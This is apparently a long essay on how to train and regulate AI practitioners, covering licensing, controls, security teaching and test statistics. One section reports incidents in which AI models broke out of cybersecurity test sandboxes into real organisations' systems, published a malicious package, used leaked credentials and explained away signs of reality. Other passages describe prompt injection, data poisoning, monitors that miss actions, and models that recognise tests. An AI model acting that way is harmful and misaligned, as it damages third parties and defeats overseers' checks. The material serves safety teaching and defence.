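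At first, Texas had no software examination. It let applicants with at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree, skip the usual engineering tests if they passed a closer review. Bagert, who had advised the state board, predicted in *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* (2002) that a national software examination might take ten years or more. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the tests for state boards, first offered one in April 2013. Laplante, who chaired the committee that wrote it, had opposed licensing as late as 2005 but changed his mind, partly after reading about the history of medical licences (*Licensing Professional Software Engineers*, 2014). The table combines figures from these two papers with those in *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE).

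| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1998 | Texas board votes to license software engineers |
| May 2002 | Texas has 44 licensed software engineers |
| 2006 | Texas ends the route based on experience alone |
| April 2013 | 12 people sit the first software examination and 6 pass |
| April 2017 | 15 people sit it for the first time, against 317 for chemical engineering |
| February 2018 | NCEES votes to end it, after 81 candidates in five sittings |
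| April 2018 | 19 people register, of whom NSPE reports 17 approved |
| April 2019 | Last scheduled sitting |

The total of 81 leaves out the last two sittings, so the final number was probably somewhat higher. Candidates first had to pass the general engineering test, and Laplante thought this kept the early numbers down. Tim Miller of NCEES told NSPE that attracting candidates was also hard when state boards did not regulate software engineering. Laplante wrote in 2014 that 40 states required a licence for certain software engineers, but he expected this to affect only a very small percentage of the profession.

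The examination therefore failed under a law that let almost everyone skip it. That failure is weak evidence against a licence that every commercial AI engineer would need, but it does suggest that Sharma's plan would achieve little if Congress copied the exemption for company employees. Technology companies would have strong reason to request that exemption.

### Whether there are standards to enforce

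In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, doubts that AI engineering is ready for the legal treatment that doctors receive. He finds little agreement about what AI builders owe the public. Juries in ordinary negligence cases decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, but in malpractice cases they decide only whether the defendant followed the customary practices of the field, including those of a respectable minority. Experts describe these practices to the court.

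Choi thinks courts should judge an occupation by its own customs only under three conditions: its science is uncertain enough to require judgement, bad outcomes are unavoidable, and society needs the service anyway. He thinks AI meets the second condition but only narrowly meets the first, because engineers choose some of a model's settings by trial and error but often reuse choices that others have made. He was not convinced that society needed AI services. He compares AI to early aviation, when courts held operators liable for crashes even if they had taken every care, and he favours the same strict liability for AI for now. Sharma, writing a year later, describes AI as already everywhere, so a court might now find that it meets the third condition.

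Sharma and Choi also disagree about whether courts need licensing to apply the malpractice rule to engineers. Sharma thinks the rule would protect careful engineers from juries that treat every bad result as negligence, but that courts will refuse to apply it without licensing. Choi considers a licence neither necessary nor sufficient, since courts first applied the rule to doctors when medical education and ethics were still poorly developed. Knight and Leveson report that courts rejected malpractice suits against software engineers because software engineering was not a licensed profession, which supports Sharma on how judges have reasoned. But if Choi is right about the law, courts could still adopt the rule without a licensing board.

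Sharma answers the complaint that AI lacks settled standards by pointing out that doctors have rules even though they prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. She adds that a profession can begin with crude rules against the worst practices, then improve them. She thinks the standards will come from organising engineers into a profession. Choi's analysis gives her some support. He expects AI work to be easier to standardise than ordinary software because its builders make fewer separate design decisions and can measure errors more easily.

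Software engineers' attempt to define what they should know is less encouraging. Kaner, in *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"*, reports that about 500 people took part, that just over 300 of the 340 who voted supported the result, and that ACM withdrew. Knight and Leveson add that the committee deliberately excluded the special knowledge needed for safety-critical systems. An AI board would likewise easily agree that engineers must keep test data separate from training data, but it might leave out how to test models for deception because experts still dispute the methods.

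Knight and Leveson also feared that malpractice suits would let courts and insurers decide what good engineering is. An engineer might then have to choose between the practice that is safest for users and the one that is easiest to defend in court. Sharma acknowledges that insurers gained influence over medical standards in this way, and wants the federal government to limit their influence.

### Barriers to entry, weak discipline and work abroad

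Licences can protect the people who hold them more than the public. Sharma concedes that American licences for hair braiders are hard to justify, and that cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She replies that licensing makes more sense where customers cannot judge quality for themselves, as with AI, and that even its harshest critics accept some licences. She relies on the board's non-practising members and on antitrust enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to stop engineers from keeping out competitors. These safeguards might prevent deliberate exclusion, but they would not help a competent engineer who trained as a physicist and cannot afford another degree. The board should therefore let people qualify by examination alone.

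Professionals may also be too lenient in disciplining one another. Sharma reports that state medical boards lack staff and money and tolerate poor care, and that the public often finds their discipline too slow, secret and lenient. She would fund the AI board properly, open its disciplinary process to the public and appoint lay members who care about enforcement. She also suggests giving enforcement to a separate agency such as the FTC, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces accounting standards. This would probably make discipline stricter, but it conflicts with her main argument against ordinary regulation, that government cannot hire enough AI experts and is open to industry influence. The FTC would need AI experts to decide whether an engineer's tests were good enough.

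Companies could also move the work to a country without licences. Opponents in Texas predicted that employers would leave the state, but four years later Bagert knew of no evidence that any had. However, Texas had just 44 licensed software engineers and broad exemptions, so employers had little reason to leave. Turner and Goodman argue that a country with regulated engineers could compete on quality, as British lawyers and accountants do. That may attract a hospital that wants assurance, but not a customer who mainly wants the cheapest or most powerful model.

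In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) sees the appeal of licensing but doubts that it is feasible. One of his readers objected that anyone can download a model made anywhere in the world and run it. Congress could partly address this by requiring a licensed engineer to approve every AI product sold in the United States. A foreign company would then have to hire such an engineer and let her inspect its work. The rule would not affect models that their makers give away online.

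## The case for acting on employers and tools instead

Degrees and licences aim to make AI practitioners better at safety. Sceptics think governments and companies would prevent more harm by changing parts of practitioners' work that a course doesn't affect, such as who is accountable for a release, which tools engineers use and what an AI system can access.

### Who decides on a release

The hospital's developer may see that testing is unfinished, but her managers set the release date, choose how many testers to hire, and decide whether a bad result delays the launch. A better course on drug-dose errors would not change who makes these decisions.

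Engineers at the largest AI companies are even further from the final decision. Under the voting rules planned in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by Anthropic's co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most questions put to stockholders, and a trust will generally choose most of the directors. Employees will get shares that carry votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) says the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Employees may therefore have some influence as a group, but a single engineer who distrusts a test result still has to persuade someone above her.

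Competition also limits what managers will do. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier models on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. A chief executive who understands the risks may still release a model because a rival is about to. A rule that binds every company is probably more likely to solve this problem than more education.

Sharma would license engineers so that they could refuse orders to release too early. Sceptics would instead require the company to show that testing was complete, whether or not any engineer objected. This seems better for big decisions such as release dates. But engineers make many smaller decisions that no manager sees, such as which patients' records to test on, and managers can't weigh a risk that nobody has noticed.

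### The hierarchy of controls

Safety specialists in factories and laboratories rank protective measures by how well they generally work. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), lists five levels, from most to least effective. Training belongs to the fourth, administrative controls, because it changes how people work but leaves the hazard in place.

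A common software fault shows why the order matters. Suppose a hospital program written in the language C sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a patient's name. C does not check that the name fits, so if the programmer also forgets to check, a longer name overwrites whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully may be able to take over the program.

| Level | General meaning | Applied to this fault |
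|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Remove the hazard | Drop the feature that accepts names from outside |
| Substitution | Replace the hazard | Write the program in a memory-safe language |
| Engineering controls | Isolate people from the hazard | Run the program where it can't reach other patients' records |
| Administrative controls | Change how people work | Teach secure coding and require code review |
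| Personal protective equipment | Protect the worker | No close equivalent |

A secure-coding lesson teaches programmers to check the length of data every time before copying it. If a program copies data in 5,000 places and trained programmers forget the check once in a thousand times, they will leave about five faults. An attacker may need just one. If the slips are independent, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or more than 99 per cent. Better training that halved the error rate would lower this only to about 92 per cent.

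In a memory-safe language such as Java or Rust, the check is automatic. A programmer who forgets about length gets an error message or a crash, even if she never took the lesson. But a crash can be dangerous in a hospital, and Rust programmers can turn off some checks in marked parts of the code. A memory-safe program can still show a nurse the wrong patient's record.

Southern Utah University's *Hierarchy of Controls* notes that elimination and substitution may be cheap while a process is still being designed but are often hard to introduce later. A hospital with a million lines of old C code, for example, may have to rely on isolation and training for years.

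Only part of this approach carries over to AI. The hospital's developer can give the model read-only access to the records, so that it can't change a prescription whatever a user types. She can also give it no access to psychiatric notes. The supplier could make read-only access the default, which would protect careless customers too. But the developer can't buy a language model that never gives a false answer or pursues an unintended aim, the way she could choose a programming language that prevents memory errors. Engineers have no definition of misalignment exact enough to check for automatically, as they do for memory errors. The upper levels of the hierarchy therefore do more to limit the damage an AI system can cause than to correct its behaviour.

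Training can also distract from better remedies. The magazine Safety+Health describes an accident that happened while a worker was taking a sample. The investigators looked at training, protective equipment and the sampling station, and the magazine asks whether anyone considered if the worker needed to take it at all. After an AI incident, a company could send its engineers on a course and never ask why the system had internet access. Sceptics can add that training sometimes has little effect on conduct, as in a trial of phishing training at an American health system.

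### Rules for the largest developers

Universities worldwide would have to change their teaching to reach future practitioners, but only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, so a regulator could inspect all of them. The European Commission's AI Office has been enforcing rules on companies that provide general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the office alone supervises most systems whose maker also built the underlying model. The office can demand information, inspect premises, make a company's promises binding and impose fines.

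Rules for suppliers can also help their customers' engineers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, covers customers who turn an existing AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by giving it a new purpose. The original supplier must give them documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failures, and allow technical access for testing. The hospital's developer could then learn about faults that only the supplier knew of, which no university could have taught her. However, a supplier escapes this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, and many suppliers will be tempted to add this to their terms.

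Legislation can be as slow as education. The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. Cuatrecasas reports that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. A student who started a two-year master's degree in September 2026 could graduate before the second date. The EU says the original timetable was a heavy burden partly because of delays in writing technical standards, a problem that an AI licensing board would also face.

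Rules for the largest companies also miss harm that starts elsewhere. The COVID-19 tools that Sharma criticises came from hundreds of projects. Even if the most advanced companies followed every rule on testing their models, a hospital could still connect one of those models to the wrong database.

### What people do when AI writes the code

AI now does much of the work that programming courses teach. Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and that the company's engineers increasingly direct and review its work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude's share of merged code at just over 80 per cent in May, up from low single digits in February 2025. One engineer had not written any code for five months.

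These percentages don't measure how much of an engineer's job AI has taken over. Montoro points out that Anthropic does not define a contribution or state how much of Claude's code goes into use without human changes. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* adds that the share depends on whether short, single-use scripts count, and that it doesn't measure how much faster engineers work. In an earlier Anthropic survey, most employees said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, though Claude has improved since.

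Still, an engineer who types little code has less use for a lesson on typing it safely, but she needs to specify the work well. Suppose the hospital's developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, to fetch a patient's history. If she forgets to exclude records that the doctor has no right to see, the agent's code may fetch everything and still pass all her tests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. But the study counted a session as a success if the person achieved what she set out to do, even if the code was unsafe.

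Reviewing code has become harder because there is much more of it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed, on average, over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, so one day's code equals more than nine working weeks' worth at the 2024 rate. The Decoder reports that human review has become a bottleneck at the company.

Automated review helps. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic uses Claude to check every proposed code change. When the company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, it found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of them. This is good evidence for the sceptics, because skilled engineers had missed those bugs. But the reviewer would have missed the rest, and a test on known bugs doesn't show how many false alarms engineers would face in daily use. Engineers still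 have to decide which changes to read themselves. At the hospital, these would include any change that affects drug doses or access to records.

Practitioners also have to supervise coding agents. They decide what an agent may access and when to stop it, and they need to notice if it has deleted a failing test instead of fixing the bug.

All this is a better reason to change what universities teach than to teach less. Instructors could give students agent-written code with hidden faults and mark them on what they find. Reproduction exercises like Harvard's would be less useful here, since AI systems given the original code and data reproduced about 20 per cent of results in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. It is less clear how students will learn to review code well if they write little of their own.

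### Employers' duties to ensure competence

Some laws and standards make employers responsible for what their staff know. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally required companies that provide or deploy AI systems to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, roughly the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and understand its risks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this duty and having governments encourage training instead. Cuatrecasas reports that the European Parliament insisted on keeping a weaker version of the duty for companies.

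Since late July 2026, the European Union has required companies to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" among their staff. Companies must consider each person's knowledge and experience, where the system will be used and whom it will affect, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The EU says the earlier, stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and was a burden, especially on small ones.

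The weaker duty still has legal force. National authorities can impose penalties from 2 August 2026, according to Commission guidance quoted by 9am.works, which also reports that they are more likely to act if an incident can be traced to a lack of training. But the duty requires little of a company that employs AI practitioners. Earlier Commission guidance, summarised by the National Law Review, suggests that staff should understand what AI is, how it works and what its dangers are. The hospital's developer probably knew most of this before she was hired, but she may still be unable to design a good test.

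The AI Act is stricter about high-risk systems. As Agent Liability EU notes, Article 26(2) requires companies that deploy one to assign competent people to oversee it. The companies must also give those people the necessary authority, which partly answers the complaint that trained staff lack power. But the article covers only the people who oversee a system in use, not the engineers who build it. The EU has also postponed this duty, among others.

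Industrial safety standards are a more demanding model. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as a controller that shuts down an overheating chemical reactor. An organisation that follows it must make sure everyone with safety responsibilities is competent for their particular duties, and keep records to show this. It must also consider how much harm a failure could do and how new the design is. The standard does not require everyone to hold the same degree or pass the same examination, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

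An AI company could copy the practice of matching competence to duties. It might let a new graduate test a model that summarises meetings, but require proven experience in testing medical systems before she checks one that suggests drug doses. Proof of competence would be harder to define than in a chemical plant, where engineers can state what a shutdown system must do and estimate how often it will fail. AI engineers can't do this nearly as well for a language model's answers.

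### Why controls still depend on people

Employers and regulators need competent people to make these measures work. A hospital system's designers have to know that read-only access stops a model from changing a prescription but not from revealing it. Otherwise, the hospital may not learn about the leak until stronger controls have become expensive to add. The AI Office's inspectors also need enough skill to recognise a poor test, or companies could satisfy them with a long report.

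Controls that work at first can also fail later. While fixing a bug, a colleague might give the model permission to edit records and forget to revoke it. The hospital's developer would have to notice the change, understand why it matters and report it, perhaps to the manager who asked for the quick fix. A course can help her recognise the danger, but whether she reports it may depend more on how the last person to report a problem was treated.

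## What to teach about information security

Information security means stopping people and programs from reading, changing or disrupting systems and data without permission. Many proposals for safety teaching start with it because its methods are well established. Engineers have restricted access and planned for attacks for decades, so instructors don't have to wait for researchers to agree on the basics, as they might with tests for deception. Security failures are also easier to recognise than most. People who disagree about AI risk can still agree that something went wrong if a stranger copies a hospital's patient records.

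Students can also learn security by practicing it. An instructor can hand out a faulty system and see who finds the fault, much as researchers have asked developers to write code that stores passwords and then checked whether the code was secure. But CS2023 requires only six hours of security, so most departments would need extra time to teach the security that AI work requires.

### The basic skills

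Students should begin with the threat model so that they know what to defend. For the hospital's system, it might list a thief who wants to sell records, a clerk who is curious about a neighbour and a supplier whose update changes how the model behaves, and students would need a different test for each.

Least privilege means giving every person and program only the access that their work requires. The hospital's developer could let the model read only the record of the patient the doctor is seeing. People tend to keep access they no longer need after they change jobs or a project ends, so students should practise removing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to its most sensitive systems.

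Practitioners isolate a test by running it in a sandbox, a computing environment that has no connection to other systems. A hospital's developer, for example, would fill hers with invented patient records and keep it disconnected from the real ones. She also has to check the isolation from inside the sandbox, because the network as built may differ from its diagram.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Training data also needs protection because it may contain private records. A company can protect both by limiting who has access and blocking outgoing traffic by default, as Anthropic does on its computing clusters. This makes it harder for an intruder to transfer a large file out.

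Attackers can also exploit what a model reads. In data poisoning, they plant misleading examples in the training data so that the model learns something false or harmful. In prompt injection, they hide instructions in a document or web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. A referral letter, for example, might contain a line that gets the hospital's model to reveal another patient's history. SQL injection is a similar problem in databases, where a program treats text that a user typed as part of a command. Programmers can reliably prevent it by sending the command and the text separately. A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, so developers should assume that some injections will work and limit the damage they can do.

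Logging means keeping a record of what users, programs and models did, preferably where none of them can alter it. Incident response means stopping the harm after a failure, saving the logs, finding the cause, telling the people affected and fixing the fault. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes two incidents that would suit a class. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to paid AI services and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, METR saw attackers probing its systems and trying but failing to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Students could decide which keys to cancel first, which logs to read and whom to tell.

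### Tests that reached the real internet

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, had noticed.

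Four runs of one test used Claude Opus 4.7. The model had trouble reaching the fictional company, found a real one with the same name and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. It then used one security company's leaked credentials to enter that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognised that the target was real. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which took place in January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

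Most of the checks that could have prevented these incidents are ordinary security practice. The table lists the rules Anthropic now sets for outside testers, plus two that follow from the incidents, one on fictional names and one on letting the model stop.

| Check | Why it mattered |
|---|---|
| Before every run, try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox | Both companies thought the connection was closed |
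| Block every outside connection except the one to the model itself | Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence |
| Look up every fictional name | One invented company shared its name with a real website |
| Confirm that the model can reach its target and solve the task | Two models looked elsewhere when they could not reach theirs |
| State which targets and actions the exercise allows | No prompt limited where the model could search |
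| Give the model a way to stop and report a problem | The early Opus 4.6 could not abort |
| Monitor each run live and end it if it leaves its limits | Runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours |

Anthropic advises testers to tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the second wording is false and may lead the model to treat whatever it finds as simulated. Anthropic also wants testers to have the model try to escape the sandbox, offline and under close supervision, before the real test.

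Anthropic's response is also worth teaching. Anthropic began reviewing its logs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. It halted all its cybersecurity tests that day, found the three incidents the next day and contacted the organisations on 27 July. A class could debate whether three days was too long to wait before contacting them, given that outsiders' credentials had leaked. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so security failures are easy to recognise only if somebody is looking for them. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but missed the set of logs containing the January incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

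The open connection, the false statement about it, the missing limits, the unreachable targets and the confusing name were all faults in the set-up. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. By September it had changed its mind, and it now also blames the models for explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet and for being willing to do harm to finish a task.

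The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run on its own, and they judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement in its written reasoning about 1 per cent of the time. Researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent. A mistaken belief therefore can't fully explain what it did. The model gave up its original route only when told unambiguously that it had reached the live internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of replays.

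The other models failed differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed almost without question that it was a permitted target. The research model stopped by itself, but it carried on in most replays, so Anthropic thinks its stopping may have been luck.

These findings come from a company studying its own products, and it relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. It has agreed to let METR investigate independently. A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute provides some support. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. Anthropic believes, probably correctly, that proper isolation would have prevented its own four incidents. But isolation would also have left the models' behaviour undiscovered, so a practitioner who finds an open connection should both close it and read the logs.

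### What computing students learn now

Many computing courses teach insecure habits by example. *How Secure are our Computer Systems Courses?* (Almansoori, Lam and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 760,000 lines of code from systems courses, which teach how a program runs inside a computer, at 16 of the 20 top-ranked American research universities. An automated tool searched for risky functions, such as C functions that copy text without checking its length. It flagged about 22 risky uses per thousand lines in the instructors' code and 5.5 in the code of 253 students. The researchers then checked 20 uses of the most common copying function from each group and found that an attacker could have exploited at least eight in each.

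Students often used the same risky functions as their instructors, though this does not prove that the students copied their instructors. The student code came from public websites and may not represent the whole class. At four universities, students had a lab in which they exploited the kind of fault these functions can cause. Students at three of the four rarely used the most dangerous functions afterwards, while those at the fourth used them often. This is weak but encouraging evidence for teaching security through practical exercises. None of the 20 universities required a security course.

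Textbooks do little to fill the gap. For *Textbook Underflow* (2021), Almansoori and colleagues examined 13 books that leading universities used in systems courses. Five discussed security, only two of them in detail. In *'); DROP TABLE textbooks;--*, Taylor and Sakharkar found that two of seven database textbooks presented code open to SQL injection as the correct way to write a query.

Many AI practitioners work in Python, a memory-safe language, so they will seldom make this mistake themselves. A later experiment is more relevant to them. In *Towards Finding the Missing Pieces to Teach Secure Programming Skills to Students* (2023), Almansoori and colleagues watched 21 students, all of whom had taken a systems course, do a coding test. Seventeen used at least one unsafe function and 14 wrote insecure code. Fifteen got warnings or error messages, and 11 of those students ignored all of them.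 One student read that a function was dangerous and should not be used, but kept it and said, "I think it works". A practitioner who treats a coding agent's warnings this way could release an unsafe system, even if the agent wrote all the code.

Students can think about attackers, but they may need a reminder to do so. Tahaei, Jenkins and colleagues (2021), in *I Don't Know Too Much About It*, interviewed 20 computer science students at a British university in 2018, half of whom had taken a security course. The students tended to trust other people's code because it was convenient, and they disagreed about who in a software project should handle security. Two could not name any word they associated with computer security. Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025), in *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?*, gave 15 undergraduates an hour to protect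 a simple game from cheats. Only two had studied anything close to security. The students still thought about threats and designed defences, though their reasoning was "often incomplete and inconsistent". The researchers had told them to expect cheating, so the study can't show whether they would have thought of it unprompted. But it suggests that an instructor could get students started by adding an attacker to an ordinary assignment.

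Some instructors will need help teaching security. *XSS for the Masses* (2022) cites earlier work in which many instructors did not feel able to teach it. Security lessons can also be incomplete. Of the 24 studies in *A Systematic Mapping Study on Teaching of Security Concepts in Programming Courses* (2024), 14 covered the fault, the harm it causes and the remedy, and the other 10 left out at least one of these.

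### Deciding what an agent may do

Students who install add-ons for AI agents now need to check more than the code. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes a classroom activity about "skills", which are packages of written instructions and settings, sometimes with a small program. A skill stays in force until the user removes it, and the agent may interpret its instructions differently each time. Wen and colleagues therefore asked students to treat installing a skill as an authorisation decision about what the agent may do on the user's behalf.

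The students examined three useful skills. One saved assignment reminders by adding them to the agent's standing instructions, another let the agent act without asking for consent each time, and the third kept the agent running after the user had finished work. The code in each skill was harmless, so a student who read only the code would miss the risk.

For each skill, students identified its parts and purpose, looked for what it allowed the agent to do, explained how that could cause harm, and chose to approve it, require changes or reject it. They then ran an automated scanner, revised their answer, and compared answers in small groups. The activity took two class sessions at the University of Washington's Tacoma campus in spring 2026, with 12 senior undergraduates and 10 graduate students in security courses. Eleven of the 22 students answered surveys before and after the activity, rating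 their agreement with four statements on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Statement (shortened) | Before | After | Number agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can apply an audit workflow to a skill | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3, then 11 |
| I can identify relevant evidence | 2.8 | 4.1 | 4, then 9 |
| I can explain security concerns from evidence | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5, then 11 |
| I can decide what should happen before installation | 3.3 | 4.4 | 6, then 11 |

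The students' written answers are more informative. When asked before the activity what they would check, only one of the 11 mentioned reading a skill's instructions. Afterwards, six explained that they had to check how the agent behaves as well as what the code does. In class, Wen and colleagues saw students conclude that a skill was safe after finding nothing wrong with its program. Some also reported the scanner's finding without using it to question their own.

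The ratings measure students' confidence rather than their skill. Before the activity, students were most confident about the final decision, although they had not yet studied agent skills. The study had no comparison group, half the class did not answer the surveys, and one instructor taught both courses. The researchers also did not collect the worksheets, which would have shown whether students' decisions improved. The exercise was easier than real work in that every skill had one planted risk, which the scanner always found. A harder version would include a risk that the scanner misses and a skill that is safe to approve. Wen and colleagues plan to test whether students can judge skills they have not seen before.

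### When the agent is the threat

Conventional security is mostly designed to stop outside attackers, like the people who stole METR's key. Once the owner cancels a stolen key, the thief has to find another way in. An AI agent already has valid keys and needs to use them for the job it was given. Security teams have methods for dealing with dishonest employees, but they can't deter a model with the threat of dismissal or prosecution.

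Anthropic now plans for its own models breaking out of its systems, as well as for thieves stealing weights. Practitioners should also include the agent in their threat model. Least privilege and isolation still help, whatever the model's goal. Instructions are less reliable. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90 per cent of cases if the reminder was the last thing in its context. If the model had taken three more steps after the reminder, it stopped in only 40 per cent.

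Monitoring has a similar weakness. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which checks a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that could block actions during the run caught the behaviour reliably. In a simulated version of a misconfigured test, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took seriously harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

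An instructor could have students write two threat models for a hospital that uses an AI model. One would cover a thief who wants patient records, and the other would cover the AI model if it starts opening records its task does not require. Changing the passwords may shut out the thief, but it will not stop the AI model if the hospital gives it the new passwords.

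## What to teach about verifiability and transparency

A practitioner can verify a system by showing that it meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must do. People outside a company can verify its claims by examining the evidence. Students need to learn both, because a developer can achieve one without the other. If the hospital's developer tests her model carefully but keeps the results to herself, patients have only her word that it is safe. If she publishes everything, outsiders can check her figures, but they may find that the model exceeds the hospital's limit on wrong doses.

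Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, distinguish verifiability from formal verification. They call a claim verifiable if someone could show it to be false and if evidence and arguments bear on how likely it is to be true. Formal verification seeks a mathematical proof that a technical claim is certainly true under stated assumptions. Almost no claim about a language model's answers can be proved this way, so practitioners rely mostly on tests, and they need to know how much they can conclude when a test finds no problems.

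### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the hospital wants an AI agent to book and cancel appointments, and the developer wants to claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its actions are harmful. Cancelling an urgent scan would be one such action. If each trial has the same probability *p* of harm and no trial affects another, the chance that one trial goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* trials go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. She needs enough trials that an agent exactly at the limit would pass by luck only 5 per cent of the time:

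(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.001, this gives 2,994.2, so she needs 2,995 trials without a failure. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so a quick estimate is 3 ÷ *p*. By this estimate, 300 trials without a failure support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100, and 30,000 support a claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000. If she plans to allow one failure, she needs about 4,740 trials for the original claim, and she has to decide this before she starts.

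The 95 per cent is how often the method would catch an agent whose rate of harm is at the limit, not the chance that this agent is safe. A rate below 1 in 1,000 may still be too high. If the agent takes 2,000 actions a day, it could do harm almost twice a day.

The calculation is easy, but its assumptions often fail. For example, the test cases may not resemble real use. Suppose 5 per cent of real requests concern children, the test includes none, and the agent books 4 per cent of those children into the wrong clinic. These errors alone would amount to 2 harmful actions per 1,000 requests, twice the limit, and none would appear in the test.

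Trials may also depend on each other. The developer might write 100 requests and run each 30 times. If the agent always handles a given request the same way, she has only 100 independent trials, which support a claim of fewer than about 3 in 100. If repeated runs are only partly alike, a common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per request and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, her 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 770 independent ones, enough to claim fewer than about 1 in 260.

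Other mistakes are harder to spot in a finished report. If the reviewers notice only half of the harmful actions, a clean result supports a limit of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. If a team tests ten versions that are all exactly at the limit, it has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one clean run, and it may report only that one. It is also a mistake to apply the calculation to attackers, who search for the rare request that works and then repeat it.

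More trials don't help if the agent can recognise a test, because it could behave well only during tests and still pass three million trials. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being tested among the main limitations of testing a model just before release. The developer can make tests more realistic and keep checking the agent's actions after release, but she can't calculate how much these steps help. An instructor could give students a simulated agent with a known failure rate and a test that has one of these faults, then mark them down if they claim more than the results support.

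### What a formal proof covers

A proof can cover every case in the specification, not just the ones someone tested. Proofs used to take too much work to be practical for most software. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, and the CompCert compiler took about three person-years.

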